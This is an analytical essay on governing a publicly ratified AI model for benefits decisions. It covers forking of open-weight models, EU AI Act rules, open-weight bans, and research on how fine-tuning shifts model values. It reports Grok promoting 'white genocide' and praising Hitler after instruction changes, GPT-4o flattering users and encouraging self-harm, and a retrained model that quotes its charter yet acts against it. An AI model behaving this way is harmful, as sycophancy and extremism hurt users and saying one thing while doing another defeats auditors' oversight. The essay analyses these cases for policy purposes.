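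Under the rule, companies would keep control of their models but not of the models' values. This would serve the need for settled aims and could reduce the number of models with rival values. However, two models trained on the same constitution could still disagree about whether five hours of work a week counts as a living, so the country would still need to designate an official version.

Abiri does not discuss what happens when somebody retrains a published model. The original developer of the party's fork trained it on the constitution, as the rule requires, but the party then trained it on something else. If the rule requires only that a model has had the required training at some point, the fork still complies.

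A regulator could close that gap by testing how a model behaves at the point of use, with the audits Abiri already proposes. The council would then have to submit its fork for testing before using it to decide any claim, and the party before offering its fork to the public. Auditors would never see a fork that someone ran at home, and they couldn't make the foreign state submit its fork.

The regulator could also hold developers liable for what others do to their published models. But developers cannot reliably make published weights resist retraining, so most would probably stop publishing. And if the constitution changed, people who had already downloaded a model could keep running it with the old values.

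Abiri's rule could also suppress disagreement. A political party may have a good reason to build a model with different values, such as showing voters what its benefits policy would do. Abiri acknowledges a conflict within US free speech law. Forcing a company to train on prescribed principles might count as compelled speech, like the compulsory flag salute that the Supreme Court struck down in 1943, but on a rival view the state may act to improve public debate. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free speech protections.

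The rule would be easier to defend if it covered only models that make official decisions. The council would have to follow the constitution when deciding claims, and the party could still show voters its alternative. Abiri still expects problems across borders, because AI companies work in many countries and may not want to train a separate model for each. They may leave a small country that insists on one.

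### Who answers for a modified model

The EU has already had to decide when someone who alters a model takes on its developer's duties. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of serious harm across the EU. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

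That threshold is very high. Apertus learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so a modifier would have to train Apertus on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. If the council fine-tuned it on 10,000 invented claims of 1,000 tokens each, it would use 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of that amount.

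The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and says it may change its approach. Even those whose modifications do meet it usually have to document only their changes and the new training data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, they take on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb and the significance of the change as the core test. A small retraining that removed a dangerous model's safeguards might therefore count as creating a new model. But teaching a model to treat a sister's wages as support doesn't make it more general or capable, and is unlikely to threaten the whole EU. A fork can therefore go against everything the citizens voted for without the Commission treating it as a new model.

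The guidelines are not legally binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

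The part of the Act that covers AI systems, rather than models, would help Ines more. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and the bodies that use them must keep records and arrange human oversight, among other duties. These rules apply to the council because of how it uses the model, even if it barely changed the weights. A 2026 revision, the Digital Omnibus, delays some of the Act's requirements, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

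Buytaert defends this kind of arrangement in *Responsibility follows control* by comparing it to road safety. Carmakers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. For AI, the developer would be responsible for testing, the hosting site for stating where a file came from, and the council for installing it and connecting it to the payment system.

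This makes someone answerable, since Ines could complain to the body that refused her, but it doesn't ensure that she gets only one ruling. It also depends on there being someone the law can reach. The EU's rules for providers apply to companies anywhere in the world that put models on its market. Foreign companies must generally appoint a representative in the EU, but a state that runs a fake benefits website is unlikely to do so.

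### Could a government ban open weights?

The US debate in 2026 has been about whether to restrict open weights themselves, especially Chinese ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a register of organisations subject to export restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE, listing them would in effect have stopped US companies from using their models without a licence.

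The idea returned after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused its developer, Moonshot, of copying abilities from a rival's model by sending it huge numbers of deceptive queries. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses to such theft. Their complaint was about intellectual property and had little to do with whether people could change a model's values. Amodei, who opposes a ban, called instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

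Opponents of a ban point to its drawbacks. A July 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that American companies have good reasons to use Chinese models, which are cheap and run on a company's own machines. It describes a company that used one to investigate a break-in to its systems in hours instead of days, without sensitive data leaving the building. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate.

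*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), in Lawfare, asks whether a ban could work at all. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* is optimistic that one could, because people who want a dangerous model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by companies such as Amazon or Google, and US law can reach all of these. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), also in Lawfare, argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

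Computing power is probably easier to control than the file, because anyone can carry a model's weights on a portable drive, but serving a large model to a whole city takes a lot of hardware. A ban might therefore prevent wide use of a fork inside the country, even if copies remained. For a ruling model, though, it would stop the people who are easiest to stop. The council needs servers and has a legal department, so a court could already order it to remove its fork. The foreign state could keep running its fork on its own servers. The ban might also make it illegal for Ines's neighbours to keep the ratified version as evidence against the minister.

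Buytaert would block a model's release only if it made mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier, and only if blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. A benefits model doesn't meet the first condition. A much narrower law would deal with rivals that threaten the model's authority. It could forbid anyone to present a fork as the official version or to decide claims with a version the assembly hasn't designated. Many countries already have a similar law against impersonating an official. People could still copy and study the model. The law wouldn't reach the foreign website, so Ines's bank would still have to check signatures.

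A country that relies on a foreign model also has limited control over whether it gets the next one. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these aims, and Lawfare mentions reports that Beijing may restrict exports of new open-weight models. If Ines's assembly had built its benefits model on a Chinese one, it could keep the version it had, but whether it got a successor would depend on the Chinese government, which the assembly's citizens can't vote out.

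## How easily values change in open and in closed models

The argument against a forkable ruler rests on the assumption that people can easily give a model new values and still have a model worth using. Researchers have tested this, mostly by fine-tuning models on small sets of examples and comparing their answers before and after. The results also matter for the official version, because a public office has to train, compress and update its own model, and may accidentally change the model's values in the process. A government that found this too risky would probably turn to a closed model, so the evidence on closed models matters just as much.

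### Two hundred answers about economics

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, most of which scored left of centre. Rozado then fine-tuned models to chosen positions on the political spectrum, using only a modest amount of slanted text. One of these models, RightWingGPT, was trained on conservative writing. Anyone who wanted a partisan model in 2024 could therefore have one. But the text was openly political, so a careful operator would have known what to expect from training on it.

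Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked what happens when the training data looks harmless. They prepared three sets of answers to 200 economics questions: right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced. The right-leaning answers, for example, favoured free markets and doubted the value of government intervention. All the answers kept to economics and made defensible claims in dry academic prose. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on each set separately.

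To find out whether the effect had spread, they asked the original model and the retrained ones about other subjects, from criminal justice to holiday plans. Another language model acted as judge and scored the political lean of each answer. For a question *p* and a dimension *k*, such as social values, they defined the ideological shift as

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

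where s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated answers to the same question. A negative result is a shift to the right and a positive one a shift to the left. To take an invented case, if the original model averaged 0.10 on a question about prison sentences and the retrained one averaged −0.05, the shift would be −0.15.

Averaged over subjects other than economics, the shift was −0.19 for the model trained on right-leaning answers and +0.17 for the one trained on left-leaning answers. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, so fine-tuning had not shifted all answers. The association extended even to literal directions. When asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, the right-trained models tended to choose right and the left-trained ones left.

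The "balanced" answers also moved the model, leaving it to the right of the original. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that even balanced economics has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1. Another possible explanation is that the original model leaned left, as most of the chatbots in Rozado's tests did, and answers that gave both sides equal room pulled it to the right. In either case, an operator who chose the data for its neutrality would still have changed the model's politics.

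The researchers also wrote two sets of 85 prompts to probe for hard-right and hard-left views, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

| Model | Score on hard-right prompts | Score on hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Right-leaning training raised the score on hard-left prompts about as much as the score on hard-right ones. So the training seems to have done more than move the model to the right, and may also have made it more likely to go along with whichever extreme a prompt encouraged. Many of the prompts encouraged extreme answers, but eight only asked what the model thought of a particular group of people. On those eight, 28% of the right-trained model's answers contained something extreme, compared with none of the original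 model's.

The economics models stayed within one percentage point of the original model's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. A benefits office that tested only its model's mathematics would therefore not have noticed the change in values.

The results from ordinary business data are more worrying for a public office. Training on 62 questions about topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts shifted the model about three quarters as far as the economics answers had. Fifty questions about personnel matters, answered in the style of a human resources consultant, moved it left nearly as far as the left-leaning economics answers had. If the national benefits office fine-tuned its model on a few hundred old letters just to teach it the house style, the model might also pick up the letter writers' attitudes, without voters having approved them.

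One limit of the findings is that language models have political leanings, so a model judge may misjudge where the political centre is. Graham and colleagues partly address this with a multiple-choice version that needed no judge and showed the same pattern. They also used an independent set of opinion questions. The partisan score on those questions moved in the expected directions but only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

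The effect was also weaker in the one open-weight model they tried. Gemma-3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, shifted by −0.04 and +0.09, about one fifth and one half of GPT-4.1's shifts. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data halved the shift to the left and removed most of the shift to the right. The researchers chose the test topics by hand and did not study models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do. It is fairly well established that a little narrow data can change a model's opinions on unrelated topics, but it is unknown how far it would move a current model of the kind a government might use. The strongest evidence so far comes from a closed model.

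### A fork that removed a government's censorship

The best-known case of changing a capable open-weight model's political values began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1. On subjects censored by the Chinese state, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, R1 refused to answer or repeated the official position. Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, retrained R1 and published the result as R1 1776. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reproduces the announcement, which is dated 18 February, about four weeks after DeepSeek's release.

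According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 questions about them in several languages. It then trained the model on fuller answers. Perplexity found it hard to get accurate and well-reasoned answers, and it has not disclosed exactly where they came from. Outsiders therefore know much less about what Perplexity added to the model than about the values it wanted to remove.

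The claims about the result also come from Perplexity. On the model's download page, *R1 1776*, the company describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". It says that human annotators and AI judges checked the model on more than a thousand sensitive examples, and that its reasoning was as good as the original's.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with about 70 billion weights. The uncompressed model answered questions on the politically sensitive topics they examined, but a copy compressed to save memory refused questions on ten groups of these topics, including Tiananmen Square. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the compressed version, although its developers had tested the uncompressed one. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

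The censorship returned as an unintended side effect of an ordinary step to save money, which suggests that the retraining had suppressed the old behavior without erasing it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar view of R1, in which people can get several sets of norms out of one model, depending on how they train it and what filters they put around it. On this view, R1's censorship is neither a removable layer over a neutral model nor a permanent part of it.

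Compression determined whether people could learn about a massacre from Perplexity's model, so compressing the official version of a ruling model needs approval. The registrar would notice the changed hash, but an office might approve the mismatch as a technicality.

By November 2025, other people had made 11 fine-tuned forks of R1 1776. Perplexity could not control those forks, just as DeepSeek could not control R1 1776. But none of these forks changed the model that DeepSeek ran in its own app.

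Many people will think that Perplexity improved the model, since its users can read about events that a government wanted hidden. Defenders of forking have this kind of protection in mind. But no public ratified either DeepSeek's values or Perplexity's. A company that can retrain a model away from a censor's wishes could also retrain one away from a constitution that citizens wrote.

### Can training make values last?

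Some of a model's character survives fine-tuning. Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that most "national" AI models are fine-tuned copies of a few American and Chinese ones, and that they inherit the original's knowledge, cultural defaults and much of its range of opinion. Câmara declares a conflict of interest, having founded a company that sells an alternative. Graham and colleagues' findings are compatible with this argument, since their retrained models moved some distance from GPT-4.1 but all started from it. The city council's fork would likewise probably keep most of the benefits model's habits while treating a sister's wages as support.

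This has led some researchers to hope that values will last better if developers instil them earlier. One method, called midtraining, comes after a model has learned to predict text and before it learns to act as an assistant. Developers train the model on large numbers of documents that describe or illustrate the values they want, hoping these will guide its behavior in situations that later training doesn't cover.

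Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested how well this works for compassion towards animals, a value they chose partly because ordinary training rarely touches it. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, after midtraining on 3,000 artificial documents about animal welfare. They then trained copies of it further, some to write computer code and others to give helpful answers to general requests. Some copies learned by imitating 5,000 examples, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, on 1,500 examples. Another model scored the copies' answers to 30 questions about animals.

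| Further training | Score after imitation | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 65.2% | 30.3% |
| Helpful answers | 35.7% | 15.4% |

The midtrained model had scored 60.2% before any further training. Its instilled values survived when it learned to code by imitation, and the small rise in its score could be due to chance. Helpfulness training weakened the values badly, even in languages that the further training had never used. Both kinds of reinforcement learning weakened them too.

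Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both deal with advice and opinions, whereas coding uses largely separate parts of the model. They did not look inside the model to confirm this. Users also seldom ask about animal welfare, so training that rewards pleasing them may make the model less likely to raise it.

Other explanations are possible. The helpfulness examples came from a dataset with known errors, and the score on control questions of the model that imitated them also fell from 56% to 22%, so it may have become worse in general. The two reinforcement learning runs used different systems to assign rewards. The study also covered only one small model and one value, and used only one AI judge.

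Earlier work by two of the same researchers suggests the same, though. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that training on documents gave a score of 77%, compared with 40% for training on questions and answers. The advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary assistant training unrelated to animals.

If these results carry over to larger models, the values most at risk in a benefits office are those that never come up in its daily work. Training the model to fill in spreadsheets might leave the assembly's concern for disabled claimants intact, but training it to please the staff who use it could gradually weaken that concern, particularly if the staff like quick refusals.

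A larger study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when some of the later training examples conflict with the instilled values. The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight Chinese model, on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter even when it costs more. The model then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

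They repeated the experiment, but in 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The effect worked in the other direction too. A model midtrained to maximise profit did so 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after 2% of its examples favoured the charter. A small number of contrary examples could largely override what midtraining had taught the model, whether that was to follow the charter or to maximise profit.

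The retrained model could still explain the charter, and it endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before. In a related experiment, a different model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then made the profitable choice anyway. An auditor who interviewed the council's fork about the ratified constitution might therefore get perfect answers while the fork was refusing people like Ines. The only reliable check would be to give it claims and see what it decided.

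Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the later examples. The model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. This is a real improvement but a poor basis for a mandate, because no assembly could supply an example for every situation its constitution covers. On this evidence, the model would apply the clauses without examples only about half the time.

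The trading world is fictional, and the researchers warn that their methods, reconstructed from public sources, may be worse than those leading AI companies use. Evidence from earlier in training is more encouraging. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were trained on positive accounts of AI while first learning to predict text. These models remained better aligned than others after both groups went through the same later training, which included more than two million conversations. However, that later training was meant to make the models safer, so it supported the values they already had, whereas someone who builds a fork to change a model's values would train against them.

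*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* explains that current safeguards against tampering can make a published model harder to retrain but cannot stop people who set out to change it.

### How owners change closed models

The owner of a closed model can change its politics without retraining it. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, follows written instructions that its users do not normally see. In 2025, xAI rewrote these instructions several times within a few months.

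The first change that year to attract wide attention came early on 14 May, when somebody altered Grok's instructions and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", as it had after an incident in February. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing the instructions.

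Later changes to Grok had the support of its owner, Elon Musk. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and WUSF (2025) reports that the answer became low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. Fortune (2025) reports that in July xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate.

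The *New York Times* tested how xAI's changes to Grok's instructions affected its answers by asking it 41 political questions under the instructions used on different dates. In one example from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined to say under the May instructions whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July instructions, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

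Within days of the July change, Grok praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, then issued new instructions on 11 July. On 15 July it brought back an earlier version that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Anyone who relied on Grok for political judgments that month would have relied on several different sets of values.

Instructions give an owner only limited control over a model's values. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that by 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right but about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. When Graham and colleagues put five of their economics examples into GPT-4.1's instructions instead of training on them, they reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects. An owner who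 wants a deeper change can also retrain the model, and people outside the company may be unable to tell which method it used.

xAI also ran different versions of Grok at the same time. The one it sold to businesses did not have the political instructions and gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The council could similarly add its instruction about relatives' wages to the official benefits model, even if the weights were secret.

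Central control can also be useful. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company restored the previous version for everyone at once, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

Owners also retire models. OpenAI generally gives warning. In 2026 it emailed developers to say that it would shut down a group of older models on 23 July, and one developer posted the email as *Deprecation notice*. A government that had built its benefits system on one of these models would have had a few months to move to another with somewhat different values, whether or not its citizens had ratified those values.

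Some owners of closed models also sell fine-tuning, which exposes those models to its risks too, as Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Owners can inspect the training data and refuse a customer, which nobody can do with a downloaded model. But the economics answers that Graham and colleagues used would pass a moderation check, so inspection might not catch a change of values.

An owner can also stop selling the service. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to organisations that had not used it before. Existing customers can train new versions until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum. The versions they have already made will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Tessl (2026), a software company, reports that businesses could still fine-tune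 Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon.

This also affects the evidence. After January, researchers will no longer be able to repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments on OpenAI's platform, and once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, the retrained versions will become unavailable too. Anyone who has saved a copy of Gemma-3 can repeat that part of the study for as long as they have a computer that can run the model.

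### Which kind is stable, and in what respect

Training does not guarantee stable aims in either kind of model. Open and closed models differ in who can change them, whom the change affects and who can find out about it.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Can users keep the version they chose? | Yes, if they save a copy | Only while the owner offers it |
| Can outsiders make altered versions? | Yes | Only where the owner sells fine-tuning |
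| Can one party change the model for everyone at once? | No | Yes, the owner can |
| Can a developer correct a fault everywhere? | No | Yes |
| Can outsiders compare versions? | Yes, by running both | Only if the owner allows it |

An open-weight model is more stable than a closed one in that people can keep an unchanged copy, but less stable in that more people can make rival versions. For a ruling model, being able to keep a copy probably matters more than limiting rivals. If Grok had been deciding benefits claims in July 2025, the new instructions would have applied to every claimant in the country on the same day, and none could have gone back to the May version. A stranger's fork of an open-weight model would have affected only the offices that installed it and the people it fooled.

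Companies can stop a dangerous fault faster in a closed model. A company that discovers its model is giving claimants harmful medical advice can stop it within hours, but if councils run their own copies of an open-weight model, those copies might keep giving the advice until the councils update them.

An assembly could avoid the worst problems of open and closed models by running the model on machines it controls and forbidding changes between scheduled revisions. It could do this with an open-weight model or with a closed one that the state owned. Either way, no company could suddenly alter the model, and the office could correct a fault in one place.

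The assembly would still have to guard against its own staff, who might change the model's values by teaching it a house style or compressing it to save money. Asking the model about its constitution would not reveal the damage. After every such modification, the office would have to rerun a large set of old claims, including some like Ines's, and check who got paid.

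## How widely altered versions are used and who gains power from open release

A fork with new values changes very little if nobody uses it. If the party in Ines's country kept its fork on a website that a hundred people visit, the official version would go on deciding claims as before. The objection to a forkable ruler therefore depends on forks having many users, or a few important ones, such as the officials in a council's benefits department. The case for forking as a check on power depends on this too, since a copy that nobody runs takes no power away from anyone.

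No country has a ruling model, so those facts come from ordinary open-weight models, older software projects and one cryptocurrency.

### How many forks there are

Most people who publish an open-weight model, or an altered version of one, put it on the website Hugging Face. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the site's records of 1.86 million models to draw family trees. Each tree links a model to the versions people made by fine-tuning it, compressing it, merging it with another model or adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights).

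One family starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tuned versions. The other 128 members all descend from two of those fine-tuned versions. Some families on the site run to nearly 40 generations, so people do alter versions that others have already altered.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the labels that developers give their models. Models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled one another more than they resembled the parent, which suggests that people tend to alter them in similar ways. The altered models usually listed fewer languages than the parent, often only English, and their documentation was about half as long. The licence changed in 15% of some 320,000 parent–offspring pairs, typically from a restrictive one to a more permissive one, and sometimes in apparent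 breach of the original terms. If Ines's assembly published its benefits model under a licence that forbade councils to decide claims with altered copies, it could expect some people to drop that condition when they shared a copy.

The labels record a model's language, licence and task, but not its values. A fork that counts a sister's wages as support could have the same labels as the original, and so could a fork like R1 1776, which changed a model's political answers.

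A count of models also doesn't measure how many people want them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studies this using Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts each user at most once a day for each model and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This removed more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads, so most forks probably have almost no users.

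Some altered models are widely used. Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to work out how 2,875 of the most downloaded models were made. These models account for about half of all downloads. Of the downloads these models received, 21% went to models fine-tuned from an earlier one, 16% to models with further pre-training, and 4% to compressed models, so about two in five went to a model made from another model.

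The 21% includes new versions from the original developer, so it is weaker evidence that forks displace originals than critics of open weights could take it to be. When a company publishes a raw model and then a fine-tuned version that can hold a conversation, every download of the conversational version counts toward the 21%. In the benefits office, that would be like counting the assembly's yearly update as a fork.

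Many other downloads go to intermediaries, which repackage models to run on ordinary machines. Three of these groups received more than 22% of the downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. These groups mostly want to keep a model's behavior the same, though compression can change it by accident, as it did with R1 1776.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track a narrower set of about 1,500 leading language models. They counted roughly 2 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, of which 942 million were of models in the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. In February 2026, 69% of new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations started from a Qwen model, up from 1% in January 2024, while the share built on Meta's Llama family had fallen from a peak of 44% to 11%. Many forks therefore now descend from the same few model families. Because the report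 tracks the leading models and not everything made from them, its figures don't measure how users divide between an original and its forks.

### What downloads cannot show

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automatic tests. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose tests keep downloading a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. They filter out some of this traffic but still describe downloads as a proxy for use.

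Download counts can also greatly understate how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can save one copy of a model on its servers and answer millions of requests with it, yet this may count as a single download. They also compared downloads with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27% of the traffic to the leading open models there by January, with no comparable rise in downloads.

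The figures don't include forks that their makers never publish. Airbnb customised Alibaba's Qwen models for its own use, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional investigation. The city council's fork would also be private, so no count of forks would include it, even though it would decide every claim in the city.

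Altered models stay in use after Hugging Face removes them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that other people repost them in enough places that copies remain available.

Download counts do not show whose decisions people accept, which is their largest gap as evidence in a dispute about authority. One person might download the party's fork to obey it, another to test it and a third to make fun of it, and all three downloads would be counted the same way. This kind of authority is easier to study in older software projects, where users have had decades to settle which version they regard as the real one.

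### When a fork takes the original's place

In *Forks*, another chapter of his handbook on running open-source projects, Fogel argues that nothing in the code determines which version is the original. A version becomes "the project" when enough people regard it that way, unless somebody owns the name and can decide. Fogel thinks most forks fail because they cannot attract enough developers.

His main example of a successful fork involves GCC, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. In 1997, developers led by the company Cygnus fell out with GCC's official maintainers and made a fork called EGCS. They concentrated on accepting improvements faster and did not claim that their fork was the new official version. Several major distributors of operating systems began to supply EGCS instead of GCC. The maintainers realised that they could lose their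 users even if they kept the name, so in 1999 GCC adopted the fork's code.

Critics of a forkable ruler could point out that users moved to the fork first, and the official decision only confirmed what they had done. But the fork got the name because the people in charge of the name gave it up, much as an assembly might adopt a party's fork. The two years before the official decision did little harm because programmers who used EGCS got working programs whether or not it was official. By contrast, if an unofficial benefits model ruled in Ines's favour, she would get no money until the payment system accepted the ruling.

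The original version of Linux kept its standing even though almost nobody uses it unaltered. Linus Torvalds publishes the main version of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Companies such as Red Hat adapt it for their customers, and Google adapts it for Android, so billions of phones run an altered version. Around 2010, Linux developers deleted Google's code from the main version because nobody was maintaining it there, and it seemed possible that Android's version would separate for good. Developers restored much of that code to the main version in 2012.

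People still treat Torvalds's version of Linux as the original largely because improvements from thousands of contributors are combined there. Anyone whose version differs greatly from it has to redo their own changes for every new release. Similarly, a council that forked the benefits model would have to retrain each corrected version the assembly released or do without the corrections. Linux also shows that a version can keep its standing when nearly everyone runs something made from it, so a high share of downloads for altered models proves little about authority.

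GCC and Linux each ended up with one recognised version, but Ethereum has had two lasting successors since it split in 2016 over whether to reverse a theft. The majority reversed it and kept the name. If the original is the unaltered version, then the minority's Ethereum Classic is the original and most people use the fork.

Ethereum Classic, the smaller successor, survived, but it relied on its users' computing power for security and had much less of it than the larger one. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained enough control to spend the same coins twice. The two currencies can coexist because each has its own coins, whereas two successors to a national benefits model would have to draw on one treasury.

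These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they are a poor guide to how often forks win. They better show what people consider when they choose a version, including which one other people will use.

### How many followers an official version needs

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this consideration can hold an official version in place, and how it can also bring one down. Suppose that a rule followed by everybody is worth *V* to each person, and that its value falls in proportion if only a share *p* of people follow it. A fork that suits a person better gives that person a gain of *g*, whoever else uses it. The person follows the official ruling if

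*V* × *p* > *g*

Let *V* be 10 and *g* be 4. If 70% of people follow the official version, doing so is worth 7, compared with 4 for the fork, so nobody wants to leave and the 30% who have left would do better to come back. If only 35% follow it, doing so is worth 3.5, so people leave. Each departure makes staying worth less to the rest, until nobody follows the official version. The same happens whenever the share falls below 40%.

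In a benefits system, the choices of those who act on rulings matter most. If the country has 300 councils with these values, 179 of them can abandon the official version and still return to it, but if 181 abandon it, the rest will too.

The official version is more fragile when people differ more in how much they would gain from a fork, because a strongly dissatisfied minority can start a collapse. Suppose that everyone begins by following the official version, and that the gains from a fork range evenly from 0 to 12, with an average of 6. If everyone instead had the average gain, they would all stay. But with this spread, the sixth of people whose gain is above 10 leave at once. The value of following then falls from 10 to about 8.3 for the others, so those whose gain is above 8.3 leave too, and so on until nobody is left.

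Enforcement has the opposite effect. In the first example, if ignoring the official ruling carries a penalty of 3, a council's gain from the fork falls from 4 to 1. The official version then holds as long as more than 10% of councils follow it.

The calculation predicts behavior without considering duty. A clerk might follow the official ruling because she believes it binds her, even if few of her colleagues follow it. But how many people follow the ruling can also affect whether she has a duty to do so. If Viehoff is right that states do jobs that succeed only when enough people act on the same decision, then a version of the model that nearly everyone ignored would lose part of its claim to obedience.

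Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real model. About 41% of downloads went to derived models, but this figure is unrelated to the 40% threshold, because someone can download a fork without rejecting an official ruling.

### Whether open release spreads power

In a 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that open release does not by itself take power away from the companies and governments that control AI. They accepted that open models can be more transparent and let other people reuse and extend them. But large models also require computing power, data, skilled labour and software tools, and a few companies dominated the supply of these. Those companies could benefit from outsiders' free improvements to their models, and could use talk of openness to resist regulation.

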